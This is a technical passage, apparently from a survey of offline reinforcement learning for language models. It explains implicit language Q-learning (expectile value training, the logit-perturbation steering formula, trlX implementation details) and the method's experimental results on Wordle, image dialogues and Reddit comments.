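A simpler method would drop V and apply the asymmetric loss directly to the Bellman error, r + γQ̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). Kostrikov and colleagues reject this because the targets vary with both the logged next action and the environment's response, so the expectile would give extra weight to good luck as well as to good actions.

Consider a seller who can either make a risky offer, which earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, or quote a price that reliably earns 3. The risky offer earns 1 on average, but the shorter method with τ = 0.9 would give it a Q-value of 5, so the seller would prefer it. Implicit Q-learning uses a symmetric loss for Q, which averages over the buyers' responses and gives 1 for the risky offer and 3 for the quote. V then takes its expectile over those two averages.

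Later methods that take the expectile over whole stretches of a trajectory have this problem. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a large τ shifts the targets above their mean when transitions are random. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) describes its own version as unsuitable for environments with much randomness, though it is sound in deterministic ones. The separate V is unnecessary in a deterministic environment, and *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) leaves it out.

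In a conversation, the random step is the other party's reply, so the Q-value of the end-of-turn token must average over the possible replies. Q-values must also average over random rewards, such as a rating from whichever reader sees a comment.

### Where the averaging fails

Q can average over luck only if the log contains several outcomes that the critic treats as results of the same action in the same context. Suppose ten sellers make the same risky offer in ten different wordings, and one buyer accepts. A table that stores each wording separately gives the accepted wording a Q-value of 10 and the others 0, although each is worth 1. At τ = 0.9, V is then 5, and the excess over 1 is all luck. This would happen often, since at least one of the ten offers succeeds 65 percent of the time. With 100 attempts at each wording, the Q-values would cluster around 1 and V would be about 1.3. A language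 log is likely to contain few attempts at each wording because there are so many ways to say the same thing.

Errors in the critic raise V, just as luck does. If many equally good actions appear in the log, and the critic's errors on them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, V is too high by 0.34 at τ = 0.7, 0.86 at τ = 0.9 and 1.7 at τ = 0.99. All three are well below the 4.2 from maximizing over 50,000 tokens, but backups still propagate the error. In the conference version of their paper, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2022) report that taking the lower of two critics' estimates was crucial for learning values at τ = 0.9.

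A high τ also makes the expectile harder to estimate. For τ of 0.5 or more, *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* bounds the expected squared error from m samples by (τ/(1 − τ))²/m times the data's mean squared distance from the expectile. The factor (τ/(1 − τ))² is 1 at τ = 0.5, 81 at 0.9 and 9,801 at 0.99. Actual errors can be far smaller, but the bound reflects how few observations an extreme expectile may depend on.

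Outside language tasks, too, τ can be set too high. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) varied the settings of implicit Q-learning one at a time and found that a high τ cut the total return by 16.2 percent. *QHyer* (2026) found that a high τ recovered the best logged values accurately in a small grid world, but warns that a τ of 0.999 may fit outliers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a τ of 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and guarding against noise in finite samples.

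Quantiles are an alternative to expectiles. In the worked example, every quantile above 0.9 is 10 and every quantile below it is 0, whereas the expectile takes values such as 5 that no action has. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) shows that this can matter when a policy conditions on an estimate of the best achievable return. With an expectile, the policy may be conditioned on a return that never occurs in the data and so miss the best policy, while quantile regression finds it given enough data and a suitable setting. An intermediate V is less harmful in implicit Q-learning because it changes the policy only when it changes the ranking of earlier actions, as in the consolation prize example. Kostrikov and colleagues found that expectiles worked somewhat better than quantiles.

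### Histories that occur only once

For V to favor the better actions in a context, the log must contain more than one action there, and long token histories rarely occur twice. Suppose that history h occurs once, followed by token a. The loss for V at h then has a single term, L_τ(Q(h, a) − V(h)), which is zero when V(h) = Q(h, a), whatever τ is. If every later history h′, h″ and so on is also unique, substituting this into the targets for Q gives

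Q(h, a) = r + γV(h′) = r + γQ(h′, a′) = r + γr′ + γ²r″ + …

With no discounting, this sum is the Monte Carlo return. It does not depend on τ, and a table would hold the same values whether it was trained by implicit Q-learning, a one-step method or regression on observed returns. The advantage Q − V is also 0 for every logged token, so every weight exp(β(Q − V)) equals 1 and policy extraction reduces to behavior cloning.

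Actual logs are less extreme because many conversations share an opening, so V can be estimated there from several actions. But the longer a conversation runs, the closer it comes to this case. Sodhi and colleagues suspect that dialogue has this tree structure.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, quantified how much recurring states help a method that estimates average values. In one example, a shop tests 100 page designs, and every visitor who clicks arrives at the same checkout page. TD learning estimates the value of the checkout page from all these visitors and combines it with each design's click rate. Monte Carlo estimation evaluates each design using only that design's few sales. TD learning loses its benefit if the state also records which design the visitor saw, as a full token history would, because no two designs then lead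 to a common state.

They prove that, with enough data, the ratio of TD learning's mean squared error to Monte Carlo estimation's is a weighted average of fractions. Each fraction is the share of visits to a later state that came through the state being valued. If all visits to later states came through that state, the ratio is 1 and TD learning has no advantage. In a simulated process with five states at each of roughly 120 steps, TD learning's error was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's for state values and as little as a hundredth for the difference between two states' values. The second result matters more for steering a model, because choosing among tokens depends on differences in value.

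### Mazes, where paths cross

The experiments supporting implicit Q-learning come from settings where trajectories often cross. Kostrikov and colleagues first used a small U-shaped maze and a log of one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random position. The values from a one-step method fell too quickly with distance from the goal, which produced a poor policy. With τ at 0.95, implicit Q-learning came close to the true optimal values. The random trajectories repeatedly pass through the same positions, and some of them move in the right direction each time, so the log contains good actions for estimating V throughout the maze.

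Larger tests showed the same pattern. On six maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, implicit Q-learning scored a total of 378, compared with 304 for conservative Q-learning and 125 for a one-step method. The data for the four harder mazes contain few or no near-optimal trajectories, and the one-step method scored almost nothing on those mazes. On nine locomotion tasks, where much of the data is near-optimal, implicit Q-learning scored a total of 692 and the one-step method 685.

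The robots' exact positions and joint angles rarely repeat either. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that such data contains only one action per state, but argue that the network generalizes across similar states. They report that the learned values kept rising with τ and did not fall back to those of the behavior policy. So the method doesn't necessarily fail on text just because each history is unique.

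However, generalization is easier for the robot, because two robots at nearly the same spot have nearly the same input regardless of how they got there. Two conversations at the same point in a negotiation may share few words, so a critic for text has to learn which differences in the history no longer matter. If it learns this well, it can stitch conversations together and average out luck across ten differently worded offers. If it ignores a difference that does matter, it assigns both conversations the same value, which is wrong for both. Cheikhi and Russo identify the same risk in the checkout example, and leave open how a learned representation should balance that risk against the benefits of sharing values.

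The evidence that critics for text do generalize in this way is indirect. Snell and colleagues trained on their image dialogues with a stricter penalty, which covered vague answers as well as yes and no. The best scores were −6.64, −6.65 and −6.57 at τ = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, compared with −7.63 at τ = 0.5, so raising τ above 0.7 brought almost no further gain. If V had matched a single Q-value at every history, τ would have made no difference. V must therefore have been fitted to differing Q-values, through either shared openings or generalization. They also tested Wordle, a game with six tries to guess a five-letter word, using guesses reconstructed from results posted on Twitter. The best score came at τ = 0.8, and τ = 0.9 did no better than τ = 0.5.

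### Unseen tokens at generation time

Leaving unseen actions out of the targets stops their errors from spreading but does not correct them, so the Q-value of "Seven" may stay at 1.8. These errors are harmless in the original method, because its policy learns only from reweighted logged actions, but they matter when a program uses the Q-values of all tokens to generate text.

When Snell and colleagues chose each token in Wordle by its Q-value alone, the agent made six wrong guesses in every game, for a score of −6.00, at every τ, including 0.5. The same critics scored between −2.13 and −2.36 when combined with a language model trained on the logged games. The conservatism penalty had a weight of only 0.0001 for this task, so almost nothing held down the values of unseen tokens. On the image dialogues the weight was 1, and with the yes-or-no penalty, choosing by Q-value alone gave the best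 score at every τ. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, the Wordle models started from random weights, while the dialogue models started from a pre-trained GPT-2.

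## Implicit language Q-learning: training the value heads and steering the base model

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2023, fine-tunes one language model to imitate the logged text and trains another to predict rewards. It normally combines the first model's predictions with the second's Q-values to generate each token. Choosing tokens by Q-value alone worked on the image dialogues but failed completely in Wordle.

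### Two models from one log

The imitation model, or base model, is a pre-trained language model (GPT-2 in the dialogue experiments) adapted to the logged conversations by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Its probability π_β(a|h) estimates how often the logged speakers would have followed history h with token a. The subscript β labels the behavior policy and is unrelated to the number β that appears later.

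The value model is a separate transformer with three heads. The V head outputs the state value, one number for each position in the conversation. Each of the two Q heads outputs a number for every token in the vocabulary, or about 50,000 numbers per position. A target copy of the value model, whose weights are updated slowly toward the value model's, provides steadier Q-values for training.

In *Implicit Language Q Learning*, the method's official code, Sea-Snell recommends training the base model first and then initializing the value model with its weights, so that the value heads start with features already suited to the logged conversations. The code can also train both models at once.

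This code represents a conversation as a list of utterances, with a reward for each of the agent's utterances and none for the other party's. Only the agent's tokens count as actions, so in the guessing game, the next history after the last token of "Does it live in water?" already includes the answer "yes".

### The combined loss

For a logged token a after history h, with reward r and next history h′, the value model minimizes

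L_τ(Q̄(h, a) − V(h)) + Σᵢ (r + γV(h′) − Qᵢ(h, a))² + α Σᵢ [log Σ exp Qᵢ(h, b) − Qᵢ(h, a)]

Here i indexes the two Q heads, b indexes the vocabulary, and Q̄ is the lower of the two target heads' estimates. The expectile loss moves V toward the value of the better logged tokens. The squared error fits each Q head to its Bellman target, and the bracketed term is the cross-entropy form of the conservatism penalty.

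Training holds Q̄ fixed while fitting V, and holds V(h′) fixed while fitting the Q heads. Otherwise, it could reduce the squared error by changing the later history's value to match a wrong value for the earlier one. Reward information should travel backward through the conversation, from later histories to earlier ones.

Rewards propagate slowly to earlier tokens because V learns from the target copy, which moves 0.5 percent of the way toward the current value model at each update and so trails it by roughly 200 updates. If each step had to wait for the copy, a reward would need very roughly 4,000 updates to reach a token 20 steps earlier. Generalization between similar histories can shorten the delay, because the network may assign a high value to a promising opening before the backups reach it.

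The conservatism penalty matters mainly for generation, when ILQL uses the Q-values of unseen tokens.

### Deriving the steering formula

Let A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h) be the advantage. At each history, ILQL's generation rule solves a small optimization problem, which is to find the next-token distribution π that maximizes

Σ π(a|h) A(h, a) − (1/β) Σ π(a|h) log [π(a|h) / π_β(a|h)]

The first sum is the expected advantage of the chosen token. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, and 1/β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

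The solution follows from rewriting the objective. Define

π*(a|h) = π_β(a|h) exp(βA(h, a)) / Z(h)

where Z(h) is the sum of the numerators over the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives A = (1/β) [log π* − log π_β + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective cancels the π_β terms and leaves

(1/β) log Z(h) − (1/β) Σ π(a|h) log [π(a|h) / π*(a|h)]

Z does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The maximum is therefore at π = π*, which gives the rule

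π(a|h) ∝ π_β(a|h) exp(β(Q(h, a) − V(h)))

In log space, this method, called logit perturbation, adds β times the advantage to each of the base model's log-probabilities, then applies a softmax to restore a valid distribution. V(h) is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax, and Q alone would give the same probabilities. ILQL still needs V in training to compute the Bellman targets.

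Given the critic's values, ILQL's rule gives the best trade-off between reward and divergence from the base model for each token taken separately, but not in general for a whole utterance. The critic's values come from expectile backups, which do not subtract a penalty for diverging at later tokens. KL-control, the earlier method of Jaques and colleagues, includes that penalty in the reward, so its values account for later divergence.

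### What β trades off

Suppose that three tokens are possible. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their advantages are −0.5, 0.2 and 1.0, so the rarest token is the best. At β = 4, the unnormalized scores are

- 0.6 × exp(−2) = 0.08
- 0.3 × exp(0.8) = 0.67
- 0.1 × exp(4) = 5.46

Dividing by their sum, 6.21, gives probabilities of about 0.01, 0.11 and 0.88. Other settings of β give the following results, with divergence measured in natural-log units:

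| β | Common token, advantage −0.5 | Middle token, advantage 0.2 | Rare token, advantage 1.0 | Expected advantage | Divergence from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.75 |
| 8 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.27 |

A larger β makes the model follow the critic more and the logged text less. The useful range of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies accurate advantages by 10, so β must be divided by 10 to keep the probabilities unchanged.

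The rule does not change the base model's probabilities where the choice of token does not matter. If all tokens in a context have the same advantage, the rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, which the softmax normalization cancels. This happens in much of a sentence, since grammar or an unfinished word often determines the next token. A good critic therefore changes the text mainly where the choice of token affects the direction of the conversation, such as the choice between "Does" and "Is" in the guessing game.

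### One bad estimate can dominate

Now we add a junk token to the vocabulary. The base model gives it a probability of only 0.0001, but the critic mistakenly assigns it an advantage of 3. At β = 4 its score is 0.0001 × exp(12), or 16.3, while the three ordinary tokens have a combined score of 6.2. The junk token receives about 72 percent of the probability, and the best token's share drops from 88 to 24 percent.

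Lowering β would reduce the junk token's probability to 2.8 percent at β = 2 and 0.2 percent at β = 1. But if each of 20 tokens in a reply had a 2.8 percent chance of being junk, 43 percent of replies would contain at least one junk token.

The underlying problem is calibration, because the formula works only if the base model's probabilities are accurate even for extremely unlikely tokens, and supervised training does little to make them so. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, and moving the junk token's probability of 0.0001 to the logged tokens would lower the average training loss by only about 0.0001. The difference between one in ten thousand and one in ten million therefore has almost no effect on the loss. In generation, however, a base probability of one in ten million would reduce the same junk token's final probability from 72 percent to 0.3 percent.

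One remedy is top-p filtering, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold p and discards the rest. With p = 0.95, filtering the base model's distribution keeps the three ordinary tokens and removes the junk. With p = 0.9, it would also remove the best token, because the two more probable ones already add up to 0.9. A strict filter thus rules out rare but excellent tokens, the ones a value model is supposed to find.

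Another remedy is to sharpen the base model by dividing its log-probabilities by a temperature below 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before normalization. In the example, the junk token's share falls to 0.2 percent, and the best token still leads with 69 percent. But the most common token, which has a negative advantage, gets 6 percent, up from 1 percent in the case without the junk token.

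The conservatism penalty acts on the critic instead. If it lowers the junk token's mistaken advantage from 3 to 1, the token's share falls to about 0.1 percent. The critic only has to learn that the token is not much better than the alternatives, because the base model already gives it a low probability.

### Counting the behavior policy twice

The penalty also raises the Q-values of tokens that were common in the log, so the behavior policy influences the final distribution twice, in full through π_β and in part through Q.

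As a simplified case, suppose that the penalty adds a quarter of each token's log-frequency to its Q-value, and that the base model reproduces those frequencies. At β = 4, this multiplies the token's score by its frequency once more, so every base probability in the formula is squared, exactly as with the 0.5 temperature in the example above. The penalty therefore gives the same protection against junk but also holds back rare good tokens.

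With a heavier penalty, the loss can outweigh the protection. In the larger log of the guessing game, one player in ten at the midpoint asks the winning question, which begins with "Does". The earlier calculation gave the penalized Q-values of "Does" and "Is", and applying β = 4 to them yields:

| Penalty weight α | Q-value of "Does" | Q-value of "Is" | Probability of "Does" after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
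| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 86 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 64 percent |
| 1 | −0.37 | 0.15 | 1 percent |

At α = 1, the steered model asks the winning question less often than the logged players did. A larger β would make this worse, because the critic now ranks the two tokens in the wrong order. These figures come from a table of values with fixed Bellman targets, so a neural network trained on real dialogue may behave differently. They still show that α and β need to be tuned together, and that a model that stays too close to the logged data may need a smaller α rather than a larger β.

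### Putting the advantages into training instead

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is the policy extraction that Kostrikov and colleagues used for robots, with each logged action weighted by exp(βA). For a logged token, the loss is

−exp(βA(h, a)) log π(a|h)

If logged speakers chose token a with frequency p(a|h), the average AWR loss at history h is −Σ p(a|h) exp(βA(h, a)) log π(a|h). This cross-entropy is lowest when π(a|h) is proportional to p(a|h) exp(βA(h, a)). So with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, AWR and logit perturbation reach the same policy if the base model matches the logged frequencies.

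With real data, AWR and logit perturbation behave differently. AWR never uses the Q-value of an unlogged token, so the critic's mistake about the junk token cannot affect it. That mistake can affect logit perturbation, but logit perturbation also uses more of what the critic has learned. When a history occurs only once, AWR can only give more or less weight to the one token that followed. Logit perturbation can compare that token with every other token in the vocabulary, if the critic has learned from similar histories what the others would lead to.

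AWR is also sensitive to β during training. At β = 4 in the three-token example, one occurrence of the best token counts as much as 403 occurrences of the most common one. With weights this uneven, 1,000 logged tokens carry about as much information as 129 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size. An error of 0.5 in an advantage changes a token's weight by a factor of 7.4. The same error has the same effect on the token's score in logit perturbation, but the user can correct for it by lowering β and generating again, whereas changing β in AWR requires another training run.

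### What the extra models cost

In the original design, logit perturbation at least doubles the compute needed for generation, because both the base model and the value model must process every token. AWR needs the value model only during training, so generation takes the same compute as with an ordinary language model.

Training also takes more computation. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a supervised update is equivalent to about three forward passes. An update of the value model is equivalent to about four, because the target copy also runs one forward pass. If both models train for the same number of updates, the total computation is about 2.3 times that of supervised fine-tuning alone.

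The Q heads also take up memory. GPT-2's smallest version represents each position with 768 numbers, and a single linear layer mapping these to 50,257 Q-values has 38.6 million weights. Two single-layer Q heads and their target copies would have 154 million weights, more than the language model's 124 million parameters.

Online training takes even more compute. In *trlX*, an open-source library for training language models on human preferences, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) compare ILQL with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used online method. In PPO, the model must generate new text throughout training, which can take up to ten times as long as the forward and backward passes combined. ILQL skips this step because it trains on text already in the log.

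Their ILQL run on a 20-billion-parameter model took 156 minutes on 32 graphics processors to reach its highest reward. A run with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, reached almost the same reward in 28 minutes on 16 processors, reducing the compute from about 83 processor-hours to 7.5.

### How later implementations differ

Havrilla and colleagues used ILQL for single replies instead of long conversations with a goal. They trained on pairs of replies ranked by people, giving the preferred reply a reward of 1 and the rejected one −1. These rewards worked better than scores from a learned reward model, and they attributed this to the reward model ranking some pairs wrongly. On a dialogue task, human judges preferred ILQL's answers to those of a supervised model of the same size at least 60 percent of the time. They concluded that ILQL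 performs close to PPO but still below it.

In the summarization task, ILQL produced distinctly shorter summaries than PPO or the supervised model. Discounting may have contributed. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a 50-token summary is worth 0.61 when the model chooses the first token, compared with 0.79 for a 25-token summary. The critic would then assign higher values to openings that lead to short summaries, even if readers liked both lengths equally.

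The trlX code also departs from the original design. Its language-model head, Q heads and V head all use the output of one shared transformer. Generation therefore doesn't need a second transformer, but the value losses change the features that the language model depends on. Only the Q heads have target copies. These copies take their input from the current transformer, so their outputs can shift with every update even when their own weights don't change.

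Implementations differ widely in how quickly the target heads follow the current ones. A configuration in *trlx LORA support*, a report on the experiment-tracking platform Weights & Biases, moves the target heads 0.1 percent of the way toward the current heads every five updates. After 1,000 updates, the starting weights would still make up 82 percent of the target heads. In the original design, which moves them 0.5 percent at every update, the figure would be under 1 percent. The lag affects both training and generation in trlX, which uses the target heads to train V and to supply the Q-values for generation.

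Steering can also happen during both training and generation. The supervised loss in trlX weights each logged token by exp(β₁A), as AWR does, and generation then adds advantages scaled by a separate β₂ to the resulting model's logits. If training reaches its optimum, the language model is proportional to p exp(β₁A), and generation multiplies this by exp(β₂A), so the combined strength is β₁ + β₂. Setting β₁ to zero restores ordinary supervised fine-tuning and the original method.

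Junk tokens are a greater danger in this code because it applies its top-k filter, which keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, after adding the advantages. A junk token with a greatly inflated advantage then ranks among the top k and survives. The code also applies the temperature to the combined scores. In the earlier example, lowering it to 0.5 would raise the junk token's share from 72 to 90 percent, whereas sharpening the base model alone reduces it to 0.2 percent. The code does use the lower of the two target heads' Q-values, which helps when only one of them is badly wrong.

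The effect of a given β also depends on how the rewards are scaled. The training code in trlX subtracts the average return, divides by the standard deviation, and puts the result on the agent's last token in the conversation. If the original returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, a β of 4 on the standardized scale corresponds to 8 on the original one. Moving all the reward to the last token also discards information about which turn earned it, so credit for a good early question has to propagate back through the whole conversation.

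Symbols also differ between implementations. In AgileRL's *Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL)*, another open-source version, alpha controls how fast the target copy updates, as it does in trlX, rather than the weight of the conservatism penalty. Its documentation lists β as a setting for AWR, which amounts to behavior cloning at the default β of zero.

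## What implicit language Q-learning achieved in its own experiments

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL with GPT-2 small on Wordle, question-asking dialogues about images, and Reddit comments. They say on their project page that ILQL generally performs better and trains more stably than the baselines in each setting. The scores support this claim best where a changed reward made the logged text a poor example to follow. Where the logs were already good, ILQL gained little or nothing. Levine, a co-author of ILQL, also concedes in his essay *Offline RL and Large Language Models* that neither the image dialogues nor the Reddit task is especially challenging.

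### When most speakers waste a good opening

The argument for repeated backups over a single step of improvement starts with a made-up set of comments about a movie. In 55 percent of the comments, the writer chooses "wasn't" at the deciding point. Comments that do so and earn a reward of 1 make up 10 percent of the whole set, and those that do so and earn −1 make up 45 percent. The remaining 45 percent of the set avoid "wasn't" and earn 0.5.

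A one-step method gives "wasn't" the average value of what logged writers did next:

(0.10 × 1 − 0.45 × 1) / 0.55 = −0.64

(The published figure shows −6.4, evidently a misplaced decimal point.) The method therefore avoids "wasn't" and gets only 0.5. Q-learning values "wasn't" by its best continuation, which is worth 1, so it finds the best comment.

ILQL uses an expectile instead of the maximum, so whether it succeeds here depends on τ. With exact values and a single choice after "wasn't", the expectile formula gives:

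| τ | Value of "wasn't" | Preferred branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (one-step) | −0.64 | the safe 0.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.32 | the safe 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.06 | the safe 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | the safe 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | "wasn't" |

The ranking changes only when τ exceeds about 0.93. Snell and colleagues used values from 0.7 to 0.9 on their image dialogues, so ILQL at those settings would make the same choice as the one-step method in this example. Repeated backups would help there only if good continuations were more common than in the movie comments, or if the alternative were worse than it is there.

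Levine describes a more realistic case from technical support. A friendly expert puts an irate customer in a good mood but fails to solve the problem. In other conversations, customers in a good mood stay patient through a long repair. A method that combines these conversations can learn that the friendly opening helps, even though the first conversation failed.

Snell and colleagues built the same trap into Wordle, where a player loses 1 point for each wrong guess. They generated games from three hand-written players with average scores of −2.65, −4.26 and −6.00. A player scoring −6.00 never finds the word. According to Sea-Snell's documentation, the strongest player picks whichever still-possible word should reveal the most information. This is a strong heuristic but not perfect play.

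The trap works if the strongest and weakest players share an opening. The average value of that opening drops below −4.26 when more than 48 percent of the games that begin with it are losses, and a one-step method then ranks the mediocre player's opening higher. A method that values each position by its better continuations can still rank the shared opening higher.

Snell and colleagues found that, on this data, the Q-values learned with repeated backups were higher for the better branch, while the one-step Q-values were not. They did not report how many games the resulting agents won. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works in a trained network on data designed to require it, but does not show how often real logs have this structure.

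Wordle also suits stitching unusually well. At every turn, the simulator draws a random word consistent with the clues revealed so far and uses it to color the next guess. Two games with the same clues are therefore in the same position, whatever guesses led there. A critic can recognize equivalent positions from simple, explicit features, which are rare in sales conversations.

### Wordle games from Twitter

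To test on human play, Snell and colleagues used the games reconstructed from Twitter posts. The posts show the colored squares for each guess but not the letters, so the researchers filled in words that would produce the same colors. The reconstructed games therefore preserve how quickly people narrowed down the answer, but not the words they chose or their strategy.

ILQL's best score was −2.13, or about two wrong guesses per game. With the language model included, the worst setting of τ still scored −2.36, so repeated backups improved on the one-step method by at most 0.23 guesses per game, and only when τ was chosen well.

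These scores are not comparable with those of the hand-written players. The code provides shortened word lists for fitting words to the tweets, each combining a random 200, 400 or 800 official words with the answers for the days when the tweets appeared. A shorter list makes the game easier because each clue leaves fewer candidates.

The choice of τ also matters in practice because a company that has only logs cannot tune it as Snell and colleagues did without putting several partly tested agents in front of customers. They ran the trained agents in the simulator and reported the best settings they found. Tuning this way is common in offline research. Brandfonbrener and colleagues, for example, allow themselves environment trials for fewer than ten settings. But when several settings are equally good and evaluations are noisy, the highest score is too optimistic. The best of four would look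 about one standard error better than it is, and the best of twelve about 1.6 standard errors better.

### Questions about images

In the Visual Dialogue task, the agent asks questions to find out which picture the other party has in mind. The training data are conversations between people, but a program answers the questions during evaluation. Snell and colleagues trained agents on the same conversations with three different rewards:

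- The standard reward favors questions that help identify the picture.
- The yes-or-no reward adds a penalty for questions that the other party answers with "yes" or "no".
- The conservative yes-or-no reward extends the penalty to other uninformative answers, such as "I don't know" and very short replies.

The penalties depend on what the other party says, so the agent has to predict which questions will get a full answer. Scores closer to zero are better.

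| Reward | Filtered behavior cloning | Value-based method | Gain over filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −5.07 | ILQL: −5.21 | −0.14 |
| Yes-or-no | −7.48 | One-step: −5.91 | 1.57 |
| Conservative yes-or-no | −9.13 | One-step: −7.63 | 1.50 |
| Conservative yes-or-no | −9.13 | ILQL: −6.57 | 2.56 |

On the standard reward, ILQL did slightly worse than filtered behavior cloning, which fine-tunes on the best logged conversations. The logs were already near-optimal for that reward, but the penalties in the conservative reward made them poor examples. Between the standard and the conservative reward, the score of filtered behavior cloning fell by 4.06 points, while ILQL's fell by only 1.36.

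Filtering works poorly here because it keeps or discards whole conversations. If each of ten questions had a 50 percent chance of drawing a yes-or-no answer, only about one conversation in a thousand would avoid such answers completely, so even the best 10 percent would contain many penalized questions. A critic can use every conversation to learn that questions beginning with "What color" tend to earn more reward than those beginning with "Is there". Snell and colleagues' sample dialogues fit this account, with fewer yes-or-no questions as the penalty grows.

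On the conservative reward, the one-step method accounts for 1.50 points (59 percent) of ILQL's 2.56-point lead over filtering, and repeated backups account for the other 1.06. The gain from repeated backups is more robust here than in Wordle, because it hardly varied between τ = 0.7 and τ = 0.9.

The strongest competitor to ILQL was its own one-step version. The other offline methods were weaker. Conservative Q-learning barely beat filtering on the yes-or-no reward, and Ψ-learning often produced incomprehensible text.

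### Why one step can be nearly enough

Experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues on simulated robots suggest one reason why repeated improvement may add little. They distinguish two sources of error. One is distribution shift, which leaves fewer logged examples relevant to the policy's value as the policy moves away from the logged behavior. The other is overestimation, which builds up through repeated improvement and backups. Their iterative agents often began to learn and then collapsed, and needed stronger regularization than the one-step agents to stay stable. This keeps the policy close to the logs, which also removes some of the advantage of iterating.

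A mathematical result makes this last point more exact. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under certain assumptions a critic trained with repeated backups and a penalty weight of 1 leads to the same policy as a one-step method. Their critic uses a cross-entropy loss in place of the squared error. For an action a with logged frequency p(a), probability π(a) under the learned policy and Bellman target y(a), its loss is

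p(a) [(y(a) + 1) log(Q(a) + 1) − y(a) log Q(a)] + (π(a) − p(a)) log(Q(a) + 1)

The last term is the conservatism penalty, which pushes down actions that the learned policy takes more often than the logged speakers did. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(a) to zero gives

Q(a) = y(a) p(a) / π(a)

The next backup averages these values over the learned policy. Multiplying by π(a) cancels the denominator, so the average becomes Σ p(a) y(a), the average over the logged speakers' choices. With repeated backups, the targets y therefore converge to the values of the behavior policy. The logarithm of Q(a) is log y(a) + log p(a) − log π(a). A policy that maximizes the average of this expression improves once on the behavior policy, subject to a KL penalty for departing from it, as a one-step method does.

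ILQL also used a penalty weight of 1 on the image dialogues, so something similar may have narrowed its lead there. However, ILQL uses a squared error, penalizes Q rather than its logarithm, and backs up an expectile over logged tokens, so a weight of 1 does not have the same strength in the two losses. Eysenbach and colleagues did not test ILQL, and they say that practical methods that violate their assumptions do not always behave alike. For example, exact equivalence would have left no difference between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.9 on the conservative reward, but the results differed by 1.06 points.

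### Reddit comments and the cost of a high score

The Reddit experiments instead tested the agent's ability to learn from noisy, subjective rewards. Software, not Reddit readers, scored the comments the agent wrote. For the toxicity reward, Snell and colleagues used OpenAI's toxicity filter through the GPT-3 API. For the upvote reward, they trained a model to predict how readers would vote.

ILQL reached the perfect toxicity score of 0 and a score of 9.83 on predicted upvotes. In an example that Levine discusses, the critic assigned a negative advantage to tokens with negative connotations, such as "censor".

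The highest scores came with a severe loss of variety. Snell and colleagues measured the agents' entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs. The upvote agent that scored 9.83 had an entropy of 0.18 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 1.2 equally likely options. The agent with the perfect toxicity score had an entropy of 2 nats, or about seven options. Sample comments from the experiments include "yes", "lol" and "edit". A comment like "lol" is unlikely to trigger a toxicity filter, but it adds little to a discussion.

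The perfect toxicity score required a steering strength β of 32. At that strength, a 0.5 lead in advantage multiplies a token's odds by exp(16), or almost nine million, so the base model has little influence except over tokens to which it assigns extremely low probability. If the critic scores a short, safe reply slightly higher than the alternatives, the agent will give that reply almost every time.

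Steering strongly toward higher reward therefore reduced language quality. Snell and colleagues compared generated text with human text using ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares meaning through a language model's internal representations. Both scores collapsed at high β, and the one-step method's scores fell to 0.0 on the toxicity task. Low overlap alone would be weak evidence, because a good comment can differ completely from the one a person wrote. Combined with the low entropy and one-word samples, though, it points to a real decline. Lower values of β avoid the collapse but give up some of the reward, so a reward score from this task means little without its β and entropy.

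The two Reddit rewards also conflicted. Agents trained for upvotes averaged exactly −5.00 on toxicity. An average that round would be unlikely if the comments varied, so the filter probably gave almost all of them the same label. The agents had found text that the upvote model rated highly but the toxicity filter did not. It is unknown whether actual readers would have upvoted it.

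## Scoring whole utterances: from reranking to hierarchical actor-critic agents

Scoring whole utterances instead of tokens puts fewer steps between a choice and its outcome. A game of Twenty Questions with ten tokens per question has 200 steps if each token is a step, but 20 if each question is. With ILQL's discount of 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of the game is worth 0.13 of its value at the start, compared with 0.36 under the discount of 0.95 per question that ArCHer uses in its experiments on this game.

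When each action is a whole utterance, there are too many possible actions to score them all. An utterance-level critic therefore takes the context and one finished utterance and outputs a single number. Another part of the system has to supply the utterances, and the critic can only help if some of them are good.

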